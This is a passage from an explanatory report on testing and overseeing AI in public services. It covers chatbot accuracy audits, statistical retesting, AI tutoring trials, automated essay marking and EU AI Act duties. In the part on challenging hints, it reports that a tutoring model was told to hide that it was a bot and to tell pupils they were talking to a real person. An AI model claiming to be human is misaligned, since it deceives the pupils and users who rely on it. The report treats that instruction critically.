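The BBC had run a smaller test of the same four assistants in December 2024. Among the BBC's own results, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% of 362 answers in that test to 37% of 237 in the later one. That drop is too large to plausibly be due to sampling chance (the 95% confidence interval is roughly 6 to 22 percentage points). Accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, but the interval runs from a rise of about one point to a fall of 13, so there may have been no improvement. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat every answer as independent even though several assistants answered the same question.

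In the first round the BBC used paid or business versions of three of the four assistants, and in the second it used free versions of all four. If the free versions were weaker, the comparison understates the progress. The BBC also changed some definitions between rounds. Significant sourcing problems appeared in 47% of Gemini's answers to the BBC but 72% of its answers across all broadcasters, so the BBC's results alone would have understated the problem elsewhere.

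During the 2025 round, ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o and Gemini on Gemini 2.5 Flash. OpenAI and Google have since replaced both models, so the 45% figure describes past performance. In its press release, the EBU (2025) called for continuous independent monitoring and said it was looking for ways to repeat the research on a rolling basis. There was still no sign of a new round in July 2026, when Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) cited the October 2025 figures. Newer assistants may do much better on these 30 questions, but nobody has published results showing this.

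### The same questions every day

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, designed its test to catch changes. From mid-July 2026 its staff asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. For Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published that October, they graded the repeated answers to 22 of the questions by hand. They used five criteria:

- factuality, meaning that claims are accurate and represent the evidence correctly
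- transparency about sources, uncertainty and limits
- timeliness, meaning that information is current
- consistency over time and across different wordings
- civic responsibility, which includes balance on democratic questions and not amplifying misinformation

Full Fact asked five chatbots when England last won a major football trophy. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the results, lists them as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. On some days several of them correctly answered 2025, when the women's team won its latest European title, but on other days they answered 2022, when it won its previous one. Someone who tested such a chatbot only once would have marked it right or wrong depending on the day.

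Other answers were out of date. Several chatbots gave £8.86 as the weekly allowance for asylum seekers, although the government had raised it to £9.95 in June 2025, more than a year earlier. On 15 September DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, though Andy Burnham had taken over in July.

Gemini made a subtler mistake when asked how many migrants had arrived in small boats in the first half of 2026. It subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals from the total up to 1 August, 14,526, to get 12,210. The subtraction was correct, but the result still included the people who arrived on 1 August. As with the New York chatbot's answer about tips, checking the figures it started from would not have revealed the error.

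Several chatbots also gave rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied in all four nations. This can mislead voters, because people in Scotland need photo ID to vote in UK Parliament elections but not in Scottish Parliament elections. Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact check* reports that the think tank Demos tested AI services on the 2026 Scottish election and found misinformation in response to 34% of its questions, including false claims that voters needed ID. A Scot without ID who believed this might not have voted.

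Full Fact's verdict was mixed. Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive civic questions. The charity plans further rounds over the next year, but it has published its questions with its own model answers. Companies can now correct their chatbots' answers to those questions, and chatbots that search the web may find the model answers. Better scores on the same 22 questions would therefore be weak evidence of general improvement. Testers can guard against this by keeping some questions secret.

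### Tests of voting information

Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, the consultancy Dewey Square Group tested seven chatbots for Innovating for the Public Good, a non-profit. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that 13.9% of the chatbots' October answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. In 5.9% of answers, the error could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. When asked how to vote in Michigan's 4th congressional district, Claude gave deadlines for registering online and by post that were later than the real ones.

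Here too, the chatbots' results varied widely around the average. Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to one in three voting questions, Copilot to one in four and ChatGPT to one in ten. If each chatbot answered the same number of questions, the other four gave such answers about 7% of the time on average.

Anthropic objected that IFPG had run part of the test through Claude's API, the interface developers use to connect their own software to a model. Some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active there. The concern is reasonable because a chatbot's website can add instructions, search tools and filters that the bare model lacks. IFPG replied that it had compared Claude's answers through the API and the website and found them comparable, but that study was internal and NPR gives no figures from it.

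Testers use APIs to send thousands of identical questions automatically. AP's *Chatbots' inaccurate, misleading responses about U.S. elections* describes a workshop in early 2024 where American election officials and researchers also used APIs, and rated more than half of five models' answers inaccurate. A tester could still use an API and largely settle the dispute by asking a random sample of the questions again on the public website and publishing both sets of answers.

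Other tests of election answers in 2026 gave very different results. States United's *AI and Elections* describes two rounds of testing by an American non-profit. In autumn 2025, 6.9% of Google AI's answers and 8.2% of ChatGPT's contained a verifiable factual error. In January and February 2026, none of their answers did. But the second round covered three states instead of six, and at least 79 of its 402 answers were bare lists of links, which leave little room for error. Google began replacing its written summaries with these lists around 2 February, in the middle of the test. Before the change, 55.6% of its summaries mentioned the state's official election website, but the lists had no text in which to recommend one.

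ChatGPT also made no factual errors in that round, but 88.9% of its answers about who was running for governor left out candidates. A voter could have read an accurate answer without learning about all the candidates.

In May, the start-up Forum AI reported factual errors in nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections. It used its own AI model to judge the answers, according to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*. The results from States United, Forum AI and IFPG probably differ because the testers chose different chatbots, questions and definitions of an error, not because chatbots became far worse in spring and partly recovered by autumn. A tester would have to repeat the same test to measure how chatbots change over time.

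### A schedule for reassessment

A public service that runs a chatbot could combine Full Fact's daily questions with broader, less frequent tests. None of these projects compared schedules, so the intervals below are only a starting point.

| When | What to test | What it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Every day | 20 to 30 facts that change and could cost someone money or a vote, such as deadlines and benefit rates | Outdated answers and unannounced changes by the supplier |
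| Every month | About 50 questions, each in several wordings and in every language the service offers | Inconsistent answers and weak languages |
| Every three months | Several hundred questions, with people grading the answers | Changes in accuracy, completeness, sourcing and answer rate |
| Every year | The questions and marking rules themselves | A test that no longer matches what users ask |

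Software can do most of the daily checking by comparing each answer with the current official figure, as long as someone updates the figure when the rule changes. The monthly test is meant to catch faults like those in New York, where the city's chatbot gave different answers to the same question. Each language needs its own test because results in one may not hold in another. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, an audit of six chatbots, found that the chatbots did worse in Hindi and relied heavily on English-language sources even for news in other languages.

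In the quarterly test, graders should score sourcing separately from accuracy, as the Icelandic researchers did, because an assistant can match its rivals on one and do far worse on the other. The toolkit the BBC/EBU published with the study lists the kinds of error to look for, including invented links, refusals to answer legitimate questions and answers that change too much with the wording of the question. British services could also take questions from the Open Data Institute's freely available benchmark, after updating the answers.

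A chatbot needs an extra test whenever its model changes. ChatEurope, the news chatbot run by European media organisations, began with the fastest model available, but its answers left out details from the articles. The team switched to a slower, more capable model and found the answers much better. A switch can also make some answers worse, so a service should run its full set of questions on the new model before the public uses it. It should do the same when it changes the chatbot's instructions, search settings, document collection or display.

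When a government announces a budget or calls an election, staff should test the affected answers on the day the new rules are published and again on the day they take effect, because between those dates the chatbot has to give the old rule and mention the new one. Several complaints about one subject should also lead staff to test related questions. The service's contract should require the supplier to give advance warning of changes to the model, because otherwise the service may learn of them only from the daily questions.

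### Telling a real change from chance

Suppose a county election office asks its chatbot 200 questions before its supplier changes the model and 200 different questions afterwards. The chatbot gets 20 wrong the first time and 30 the second, so its error rate rises from 10% to 15%. The new model may still be no worse, because the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a fall of about 1.5 percentage points to a rise of 11.5.

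The office can estimate in advance how many questions it needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a change from error rate p₁ to error rate p₂, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, the number of questions in each round is roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

This gives about 680 questions per round for a rise from 10% to 15%, and about 200 for a rise from 10% to 20%. At five minutes an answer, grading 680 answers takes about 57 hours, more than most services could spend every week.

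Asking the same 200 questions both times lets the office see which answers changed. If the new model is no better or worse than the old one, about as many answers should go from right to wrong as from wrong to right. The table shows two ways the number of errors could rise from 20 to 30.

| | Right, then wrong | Wrong, then right | Chance of a split at least this uneven if neither model is better |
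|---|---|---|---|
| First possibility | 15 | 5 | about 4% |
| Second possibility | 25 | 15 | about 15% |

If the new model makes 15 new errors and corrects only five old ones, it is probably worse on these questions. But if it makes 25 new errors and corrects 15, the evidence is too weak to tell whether it is worse, and the office should test more questions. The office should also spread each round over several days, since a temporary fault in the search tool could spoil many answers at once.

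Repeating each question also helps catch errors that appear only some of the time. If the chatbot gets a deadline wrong one time in ten, a single test has only a 10% chance of revealing the error. After 29 independent tests, the chance of seeing at least one error is 95%. Daily testing would take about a month to get there, so Full Fact's ten weeks would almost certainly expose such a fault. For its most important deadlines, the office could ask each question 30 times on the day it installs a new model.

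Repetition can't replace a wide range of questions. Asking the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks produces 1,540 answers from each chatbot, but those answers cover only 22 subjects.

Graders can also create an apparent change by becoming stricter or more lenient between rounds. To prevent this, the office can mix some old answers in with the new ones and hide the dates from the graders. Even then, a service that compares 20 scores, such as five criteria in four languages, should expect an average of one false alarm per round at the 5% threshold. A worse score should therefore lead first to a larger test. But staff should correct a wrong registration deadline the same day, even if the overall error rate hasn't changed.

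### Correcting what people have already read

Newsrooms have rules for correcting mistakes after publication, and some of those mistakes now come from AI. In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times and The Philadelphia Inquirer distributed a summer supplement with a reading list of 15 books, ten of which didn't exist. The list credited invented novels to real authors, including Isabel Allende and Andy Weir. Marco Buscaglia, the freelancer who compiled it, told the news site 404 Media that he had used AI and hadn't checked the result.

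Two safeguards had failed before readers noticed. King Features, which supplied the supplement, prohibited its writers from using AI to create content, but Buscaglia used it anyway, as Judge Neals's intern did despite the judge's ban. The Sun-Times assumed that King Features had reviewed the supplement, so it didn't check it. Afterwards the paper apologised, removed the supplement from its digital edition and said it wouldn't charge subscribers for it. It also said its own editors would oversee such content in future. That rule addresses the lack of checking, because an editor who looked up the titles would have found the problem within minutes, whether or not anyone had disclosed the use of AI.

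A newspaper can print a correction where readers of the original are likely to see it, but a chatbot gives its wrong answer to one person in private and may give the next person the right one. A Michigan voter who is told the wrong deadline on Monday may never find out, even if the chatbot gives the correct one by Tuesday.

News organisations can't correct such answers, even when a chatbot cites their reporting as the source. In the EBU study, ChatGPT used a BBC article to claim that Merseyside Police had reopened a murder investigation after the courts cleared Peter Sullivan, who had spent 38 years in prison. The article made clear that the new investigation began while his appeal was still under way. The BBC journalist who assessed the answer called it unfair to the police and said it would lead to an editorial complaint. The BBC's article was right, so it had nothing to correct. The BBC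 may still lose trust over the mistake, since 42% of British adults told its researchers they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its work contained errors.

A public service that runs its own chatbot has more control. It can list the chatbot's serious errors beside it, with the dates on which it gave each wrong answer and the correct information. Someone who asked about a deadline last week could then discover the mistake, perhaps in time to register.

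## Schools: supervised tutoring and automated marking

Schools use AI to help pupils learn and to mark their work. A pupil can ignore a poor hint from a tutoring program or try the question again, but a wrong mark from a scoring program goes onto the pupil's record unless someone notices it.

### Tutors who approved every message

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five British secondary schools. The trial ran for seven weeks in May and June 2025. Eedi runs a website where pupils answer multiple-choice maths questions, and each wrong option corresponds to a common misconception.

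Ninety-one of the pupils received a pre-written hint when they got a question wrong, and the other 74 went into an online chat with a tutor. For each chat, the software chose at random whether the tutor wrote the messages alone or supervised LearnLM, a version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash trained for teaching. LearnLM drafted messages using the question, the pupil's answer and the likely misconception, with instructions to ask guiding questions and not give the answer away. The tutor approved, edited or replaced each draft before the pupil saw it. All 17 tutors were qualified teachers.

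The tutors sent 74.4% of the 3,617 drafts unedited and changed the other 926. They made 44.3% of the changes to adjust the pace, usually because LearnLM kept questioning a pupil who had already found the answer and wanted to move on. Another 33.6% made a message clearer or more accurate, and 19.5% adjusted its tone, for example by removing an emoji.

Among 3,617 drafts, the LearnLM team and Eedi found none that were harmful and only five with factual errors (0.1%). However, they looked for errors only among the drafts that tutors had changed, so the count leaves out any error that a tutor approved. If the tutors missed two thirds of errors, as the doctors in Biro's simulation did, another ten would have reached pupils, which would still bring the total to only 15. The software logged every draft and the tutor's response, so someone could check by rereading a sample of the approved drafts.

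### What the pupils learned

| Share of cases in which the pupil... | Written hint | Tutor alone | Tutor supervising LearnLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| corrected the answer at the second attempt | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| got any later question on the topic right | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| got the first question on the next topic right | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The last row is the best evidence of learning, because pupils answered that question before getting any help with it. LearnLM's advantage over tutors working alone was 5.5 percentage points, but the 95% credible interval (the range with a 95% chance of containing the true difference, given the data and the statistical model) runs from −1.4 to +12.4. The LearnLM team and Eedi put the probability that LearnLM was better at 93.6%. This is encouraging, but it rests on about 700 cases from at most 74 pupils. They answered the next question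 on the same day, so the result doesn't show what they remembered a month later.

The trial also can't show how much the supervision helped, because no pupils used LearnLM without a tutor. Fourteen of the 17 tutors said its most useful feature was that it let them help several pupils at once. That could also make tutoring cheaper, but a tutor with more chats open has less time to read each draft.

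In 2026 Eedi and Google DeepMind began a second trial with 1,525 pupils in ten schools, according to Eedi's *Launched*. Each pupil stays in one group for the whole trial, and the main outcome is an independent maths test (Eedi Labs, *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics*, 2026). Tutors again review every message. Eedi promised to publish results in summer 2026, but none could be found in early December.

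A still larger trial, J-PAL's *Bridging the Gap*, is already under way, with plans to involve about 5,900 pupils in the 2026–27 school year. According to its trial registry entry, the AI tutor starts a dialogue after a wrong answer, and a human tutor joins when a pupil asks for help. If nobody approves the AI's messages first, a pupil who gets a confusing or wrong one will have to recognise the problem and ask for the human tutor.

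### Better practice, worse exam results

An earlier experiment shows why it is important to test pupils without the AI. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues studied about 1,000 Turkish secondary pupils practising maths. One group used an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, another used a version that gave teacher-prepared hints instead of answers, and a third practised without AI.

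Pupils with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than those without AI, but scored 17% lower on a later exam taken without AI. Those with the hint-giving version solved 127% more practice problems (KQED) and did almost as well in the exam as pupils without AI. For example, if pupils without AI solved 20 practice problems and scored 60 in the exam, those with the ordinary chatbot would have solved about 30 and scored about 50, while those with hints would have solved about 45 and scored close to 60.

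Bastani and colleagues conclude that pupils used the ordinary chatbot as a crutch. They could ask it for solutions instead of practising the steps they would need in the exam. Pupils given hints still had to do some of that work, but their very large improvement in practice didn't produce a similar improvement in the exam. A school that judged either chatbot by the practice scores would have badly overestimated how much pupils were learning.

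### Newer trials

Ordinary chatbots don't always harm learning. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay. On a test taken without AI straight afterwards, students who had been allowed to use AI while studying and writing scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead.

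The gains faded for students who had the AI write for them. But students chose how to use it, and only about seven had it write for them, so this is weak evidence about the effect of delegating the work. The fixed study period may also explain some of the benefit, because students with AI spent less of it writing and more of it reading. A pupil who finishes homework early may stop working rather than read more.

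Larger trials have had mixed results. In Sierra Leone, teachers of 1,763 pupils took part in a trial of Gemini's Guided Learning, which leads pupils through a problem with questions. Teachers assigned to the tool were asked to use it in half their maths lessons for eight weeks. *Google and Fab AI Demonstrate AI’s Impact on Math Education* reports gains worth 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress. But where pupils usually progress slowly, a modest gain in scores can equal more than a year of typical progress. During the trial, pupils' requests for a solution fell from 10% to 2% of their questions.

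A trial at the University of Maryland randomly assigned 15 of 30 professors to add an AI assistant to their courses. The assistant reduced students' engagement and lowered their grades (Barshay, 2026, *Same researcher, opposite results*). But *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) found a benefit when instructors designed the AI. These results suggest that schools should judge each tool by what their own pupils can do without it.

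The problems students practise also affect how much they learn. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a system that chose each student's next programming problem. Among 770 high school students, it raised exam scores by 0.15 standard deviations compared with a fixed sequence of problems. Both groups had the same chatbot tutor, so the improvement came from choosing better problems.

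It is still unclear whether AI can match a human tutor without supervision. *StudentBench* (2026) found that AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains on material for the GRE, an American graduate admission test. But its standard for equivalence allows a difference of up to 0.25 standard deviations, which is larger than the benefit in the programming trial. Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts* (1 December 2026) reported that AI maths tutoring was fast and largely accurate but less effective than one-to-one human tuition.

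The British government hopes to make successful AI tutors available nationally from 2027, for up to 450,000 disadvantaged pupils a year (Department for Education, *Edtech and AI companies invited to help build safe AI tutoring tools*). According to the Education Endowment Foundation's *EEF launches three landmark studies*, three trials in England of how AI affects learning will run in spring and summer 2027. Schools may therefore have to choose a tool before they see the results.

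### The Massachusetts essays

Massachusetts uses software to score essays in its annual state tests, known as MCAS. The software learns from thousands of essays scored by people, according to *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*, from the state's education department (DESE). DESE doesn't specify the type of model, but the software assigns scores rather than writing answers, so it isn't a language model in the sense that ChatGPT is.

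In 2025 a temporary technical fault gave wrong scores to about 1,400 of 750,000 essays, according to Boston.com's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap*. A teacher in Lowell noticed the errors in mid-July, while schools were checking preliminary results. A district official reread three essays and found two scores wrong by one or two points. She gave the third essay 6 out of 7, where it had originally received 0. The teacher's report also helped pupils elsewhere, since the errors affected 145 districts. Cognia, the testing contractor, rescored the affected essays and checked random batches of others, and the problem was resolved in early August.

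People already checked some of the scoring. In grades 3 to 8, the software gives the first score and people also score 10% of the essays. In grade 10, a person and the software both score every essay. The Lowell essay was probably from grades 3 to 5, because only those essays have a maximum score of 7.

If all the faulty scores were in grades 3 to 8 and people had scored a random 10% of the essays, they would have read about 140 of the affected ones. The fault could still easily have been missed in the overall figures, because it affected only 0.19% of essays and would have lowered the rate of agreement between people and the software by at most about 0.2 percentage points. To catch a fault like this, staff need to investigate individual large disagreements as well as monitor the average.

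Checking more essays would help, but most would have only a machine's score. The Texas Tribune reports that people in Texas review at least a quarter of machine-scored answers. At that rate, no person would have read about 1,050 of the 1,400 Massachusetts essays. Massachusetts could also have a person read every essay the software scores as zero. This would have caught the worst of the three Lowell errors, but not the scores that were wrong by a point or two.

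### Can AI be the only marker?

England's exam regulator, Ofqual, doesn't allow AI to be the sole marker of students' work. Its rules require human judgement in marking, and it says bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency could make AI marks unfair (Ofqual, 2024). Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* cites Ofqual's definition of an assessor as a person, which covers anyone who gives or reviews a mark. In January 2026, Ofqual called AI promising for checking marking quality and training markers, but "nowhere near ready" to take over high-stakes marking (Ofqual, 2026). It kept the same approach in an update that July, according to BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*.

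The Massachusetts system for grades 3 to 8 would break this rule, because a machine alone scores most essays. The grade 10 system might comply, since a person also scores every essay.

It is less clear how much of the marking the person has to do. In November 2026, Head Topics' *Ofqual and JCQ Guidance Allows Teachers to Use AI Chatbots* reported a dispute over guidance from the Joint Council for Qualifications, which represents exam boards. The guidance lets teachers use chatbots such as ChatGPT to help mark coursework. Will Van Reyk, of St Paul's School in London, objected that no evidence showed general chatbots could mark fairly. The council replied that AI must never be the sole or primary means of marking.

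The addition of "primary" matters because a teacher who asks a chatbot for a mark, gets 14 out of 20 and agrees may have added very little judgement, even though AI was not the sole marker. As with doctors and drafted replies, it is safer for the teacher to decide on a mark before seeing the chatbot's. A large difference between the two marks can then prompt a second reading.

The e-Assessment Association's *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* argues for giving AI a larger role. The association, which promotes technology in assessment, points out that human markers get tired and apply standards inconsistently. It describes a project in which the AI's marks agreed with benchmark marks more than 91% of the time, and answers were referred to people when the AI's confidence was low. This could use examiners' time well if the system's confidence is usually lower when it makes errors. But a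 technical fault can produce a wrong score without lowering the system's confidence, so people should also check some of the answers marked with high confidence.

### Challenging a hint or a mark

Pupils can test a hint by trying the next step, but a mark takes effect without any action from them, and employers or universities may rely on it without seeing the work. A mark is therefore a decision about a person rather than a suggestion, and EU law treats AI systems that evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk.

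A pupil who wants to challenge a hint mainly needs a worked explanation and a teacher who can settle the question, but it also helps to know that AI may have written the hint. Pupils in the first Eedi trial had learned during the consent process that tutors might use AI, but nothing on the screen showed which chats involved it. The LearnLM team and Eedi had instructed the model not to reveal that it was a bot. A sample reply for rude pupils included a reminder that they were speaking to a real person. That was partly true while a tutor approved every message, but it would be false in an unsupervised chat.

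A tutoring system can also make small decisions about pupils. LearnLM's instructions changed with the pupil's predicted quiz score. It used brief, simple language with pupils predicted to score below 50% and more advanced ideas with those predicted to do well. A capable pupil with a wrongly low prediction might keep getting help that was too easy without knowing why. An appeal would not have helped the Turkish pupils who relied on the ordinary chatbot either, because each answer may have seemed useful at the time. Teachers need to look for these problems themselves, by checking the predictions and regularly testing pupils without AI.

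To challenge a mark, a pupil needs to see the marked work, the criteria and the score for each criterion, and to know whether a person or a machine gave the score. The pupil also needs enough time to ask for a review by someone who can change the mark. That reviewer, too, should read the work before seeing the original mark. In Lowell, the process depended on a teacher noticing the error, which is much easier with a zero than with a score one point too low. When a review finds a machine error, the exam body should check other pupils' work for the same error, because most of them won't have complained.

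## What the law requires: logs, oversight and explanation

The EU AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), contains the most detailed legal rules on such systems. It divides most duties between the provider, which develops an AI system or puts its own name on it, and the deployer, which uses it. A benefits agency that builds a tool on a commercial language model can be both.

Suppose a woman with a spinal injury applies for a disability benefit. Her file contains 60 pages of medical reports, and a language model summarizes them in one page for the caseworker who will decide her claim. Whether anyone has to log, check or explain that summary depends mainly on how the law classifies the tool.

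### Which public uses are high-risk

The Act's Annex III lists the uses that make a system high-risk. They include marking students' work, deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits, prioritising emergency calls, examining asylum claims and helping judges research and interpret the law. AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, can be classed as high-risk under a separate rule.

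According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the entry on benefits covers even a tool that only flags applications for a fraud check, because a flag can delay or stop a payment even though a person investigates it. Adding a human reviewer doesn't take a system out of Annex III, because it doesn't change what the system is for. The Commission consulted on the guidelines until July, and in November Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) still described them as a draft.

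Chatbots that only explain public rules will mostly fall outside Annex III, because they don't assess anyone's claim. The main duty that applies is in Article 50, which requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with AI. Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026) points out that such a label doesn't show whether the content is true or who is responsible if it is wrong. New York's business chatbot misled landlords about housing vouchers even though it was openly a chatbot.

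### The exemption for preparatory work

Under Article 6(3), a provider can exempt an Annex III system that poses no significant risk, for example because it doesn't materially influence decisions. The system must do at least one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents by type
- improve the result of work a person has already completed
- detect departures from past patterns of decisions, without replacing a person's assessment unless someone properly reviews it
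- prepare for an assessment, for example by indexing or searching a file

The provider judges for itself whether its system qualifies for the exemption, but it can't exempt a system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things like their health, reliability or finances.

The European Commission gives examples of tools that help caseworkers with benefits claims:

| What the tool does | Draft classification | Main reason |
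|---|---|---|
| Summarises medical reports | Exempt | The caseworker must review the relevant information in the reports |
| Supplies facts from the file, such as the applicant's age | Exempt | It doesn't evaluate the facts |
| Answers legal questions about the particular claim | High-risk | The answers materially influence the decision |
| Recommends whether to pay the benefit | High-risk | It evaluates eligibility |

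On this reading, the tool that summarised the woman's reports is exempt. The exemption depends partly on a requirement for human involvement, although the Commission warns that providers can't exempt a system through that requirement alone. The Commission says human involvement can help show that a task is preparatory, and that a summary, unlike a recommendation, doesn't evaluate the claim.

But reducing 60 pages to one means deciding what matters. The Commission says a tool that labels documents "useful" or "less useful" does more than a narrow procedural task, and summarising involves a similar judgment about every sentence left out. For example, the model might keep a surgeon's remark that the woman can walk 200 metres but drop a physiotherapist's that she then needs a day in bed. The summary would contain nothing false, and the caseworker would have no obvious reason to look further.

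The exemption also assumes that the caseworker has time to check the reports. If the reports in each file take 25 minutes to read, a caseworker who handles 12 files in a seven-hour day has enough time, with 35 minutes per file. If the agency raises the target to 20 files because the summaries save time, the caseworker has only 21 minutes per file and can no longer read the reports in full.

The tool could remain exempt even then, because its classification depends on the use the provider intended. An agency that told staff to decide from the summary alone would probably change that intended use, and under Article 25 it could become the provider of a high-risk system. The legal position is much less clear if busy staff stop opening the reports without being told to.

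Providers must document why they consider a system exempt and register it in an EU database. Regulators can ask for this assessment and overrule it. However, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, removed the summary of the provider's reasons from the register. The public can still see which ground for exemption the provider relied on, but not why it thought the ground applied.

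### The duties for high-risk systems

If the model also wrote that the woman "does not appear to meet the mobility criterion", the tool would be high-risk, because it would be evaluating her eligibility.

Article 12 would then require the system to record events automatically, so that people can trace how it worked and identify risks. Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the agency to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Six months may be too short for someone refused in January whose appeal is heard in September. Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. For a benefits system, it doesn't specify whether the log must include the summary or show whether the caseworker opened the reports.

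Article 14, on human oversight, requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, the agency must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. These measures don't guarantee that overseers will catch errors, as Biro's simulation with doctors showed.

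Article 27 requires a public body to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before using it. The assessment describes how and how often the body will use the system, who could be harmed, who will oversee it and how people can complain. Since the July amendment, the body can reuse relevant parts of its data protection assessment. The rights assessment would be a good time for the benefits agency to decide how many files a caseworker can properly review in a day.

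Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to regulators, normally within 15 days of learning of them and within 10 if someone has died. An incident can be serious because it harms someone's health or breaches laws that protect fundamental rights. A tool that systematically understated the needs of disabled women might qualify, but one bad summary probably wouldn't. Agencies must tell the provider about serious incidents immediately, but they can do so only if someone notices them.

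Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk Annex III system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The agency must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The explanation could help the woman prepare an appeal, but it doesn't entitle her to a new decision. If the system is exempt under Article 6(3), she has no right to an explanation under Article 86.

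### What applies in December 2026

The July amendment postponed most of these duties.

| Duty | Who has it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Support staff in learning about AI (Article 4) | Providers and deployers | Applies |
| Make clear that people are dealing with AI (Article 50) | Providers | Applies |
| Keep logs (Articles 12, 19 and 26) | Providers and deployers | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
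| Provide human oversight (Articles 14 and 26) | Providers and deployers | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| Assess the effect on rights (Article 27) | Public bodies and some companies | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| Report serious incidents (Article 73) | Providers | Formally applies, with little practical effect |
| Explain decisions (Article 86) | Deployers | Formally applies, with little practical effect |

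Articles 73 and 86 formally began to apply on 2 August 2026 because the amendment did not postpone their sections. But both apply only to high-risk systems, and Article 6, which defines that class, doesn't apply to Annex III systems until December 2027. Article 111 also exempts high-risk systems in use before that date from the Act's rules for such systems, unless someone later changes their design significantly. Someone who demanded an explanation under Article 86 today would therefore probably not get one.

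Public authorities and their suppliers must bring older systems into compliance by 2 August 2030, even if the design hasn't changed. Whether a system counts as older depends on when the first unit of the product went on the market, so an agency could install an unchanged 2027 product in 2029 and still have until August 2030. Replacing the underlying language model might count as a significant change, which would end the grace period early, but the amendment is unclear on this.

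Private deployers have no such final date. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, warned that a hiring system sold before the deadline could stay outside the rules indefinitely (Soares, 2026, *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*). Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, said this gives companies an incentive to sell their riskiest systems early.

The delay came about because the technical standards that would let companies show compliance were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management.

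Public agencies that wait for the law to require logging and oversight are likely to have gaps in both. In *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) interviewed six officials at six German agencies, all on one university's AI course. Few of the agencies had logging or oversight rules specific to AI, and well-established controls generally existed only where the law required them. Such a small, narrow sample can't represent European government, but the finding gives little reason to expect agencies to start keeping good logs before they have to.

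### When a score becomes the decision

EU data protection law already applies, and it handles preparatory work differently. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice limited organisations' ability to avoid this restriction by having an employee approve each decision (case C-634/21, known as *SCHUFA*).

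SCHUFA is a German credit agency that scores people on how likely they are to repay their debts. After a lender refused someone a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had reached their score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and the general method but kept the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low.

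The Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If the court had ruled otherwise, nobody would have to explain the score, because the lender usually wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it and SCHUFA could say that it hadn't made a decision.

The test in *SCHUFA* is how much the decider relies on the output, whereas the AI Act's exemption depends on what the provider intended the system to do. A tool could therefore in principle be exempt under the Act as preparatory and still produce automated decisions under the GDPR if officials nearly always follow it.

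Reliance is hard to prove, though. If a model's recommendations are right in 95% of cases, a caseworker who reviews every file perfectly will still agree with 95% of them. A high agreement rate can mean that the model is good or that nobody is checking, and the Court set no percentage. An agency could tell which by recording whether caseworkers open the reports, or by planting errors to see whether caseworkers catch them, as hospitals could do with drafted replies.

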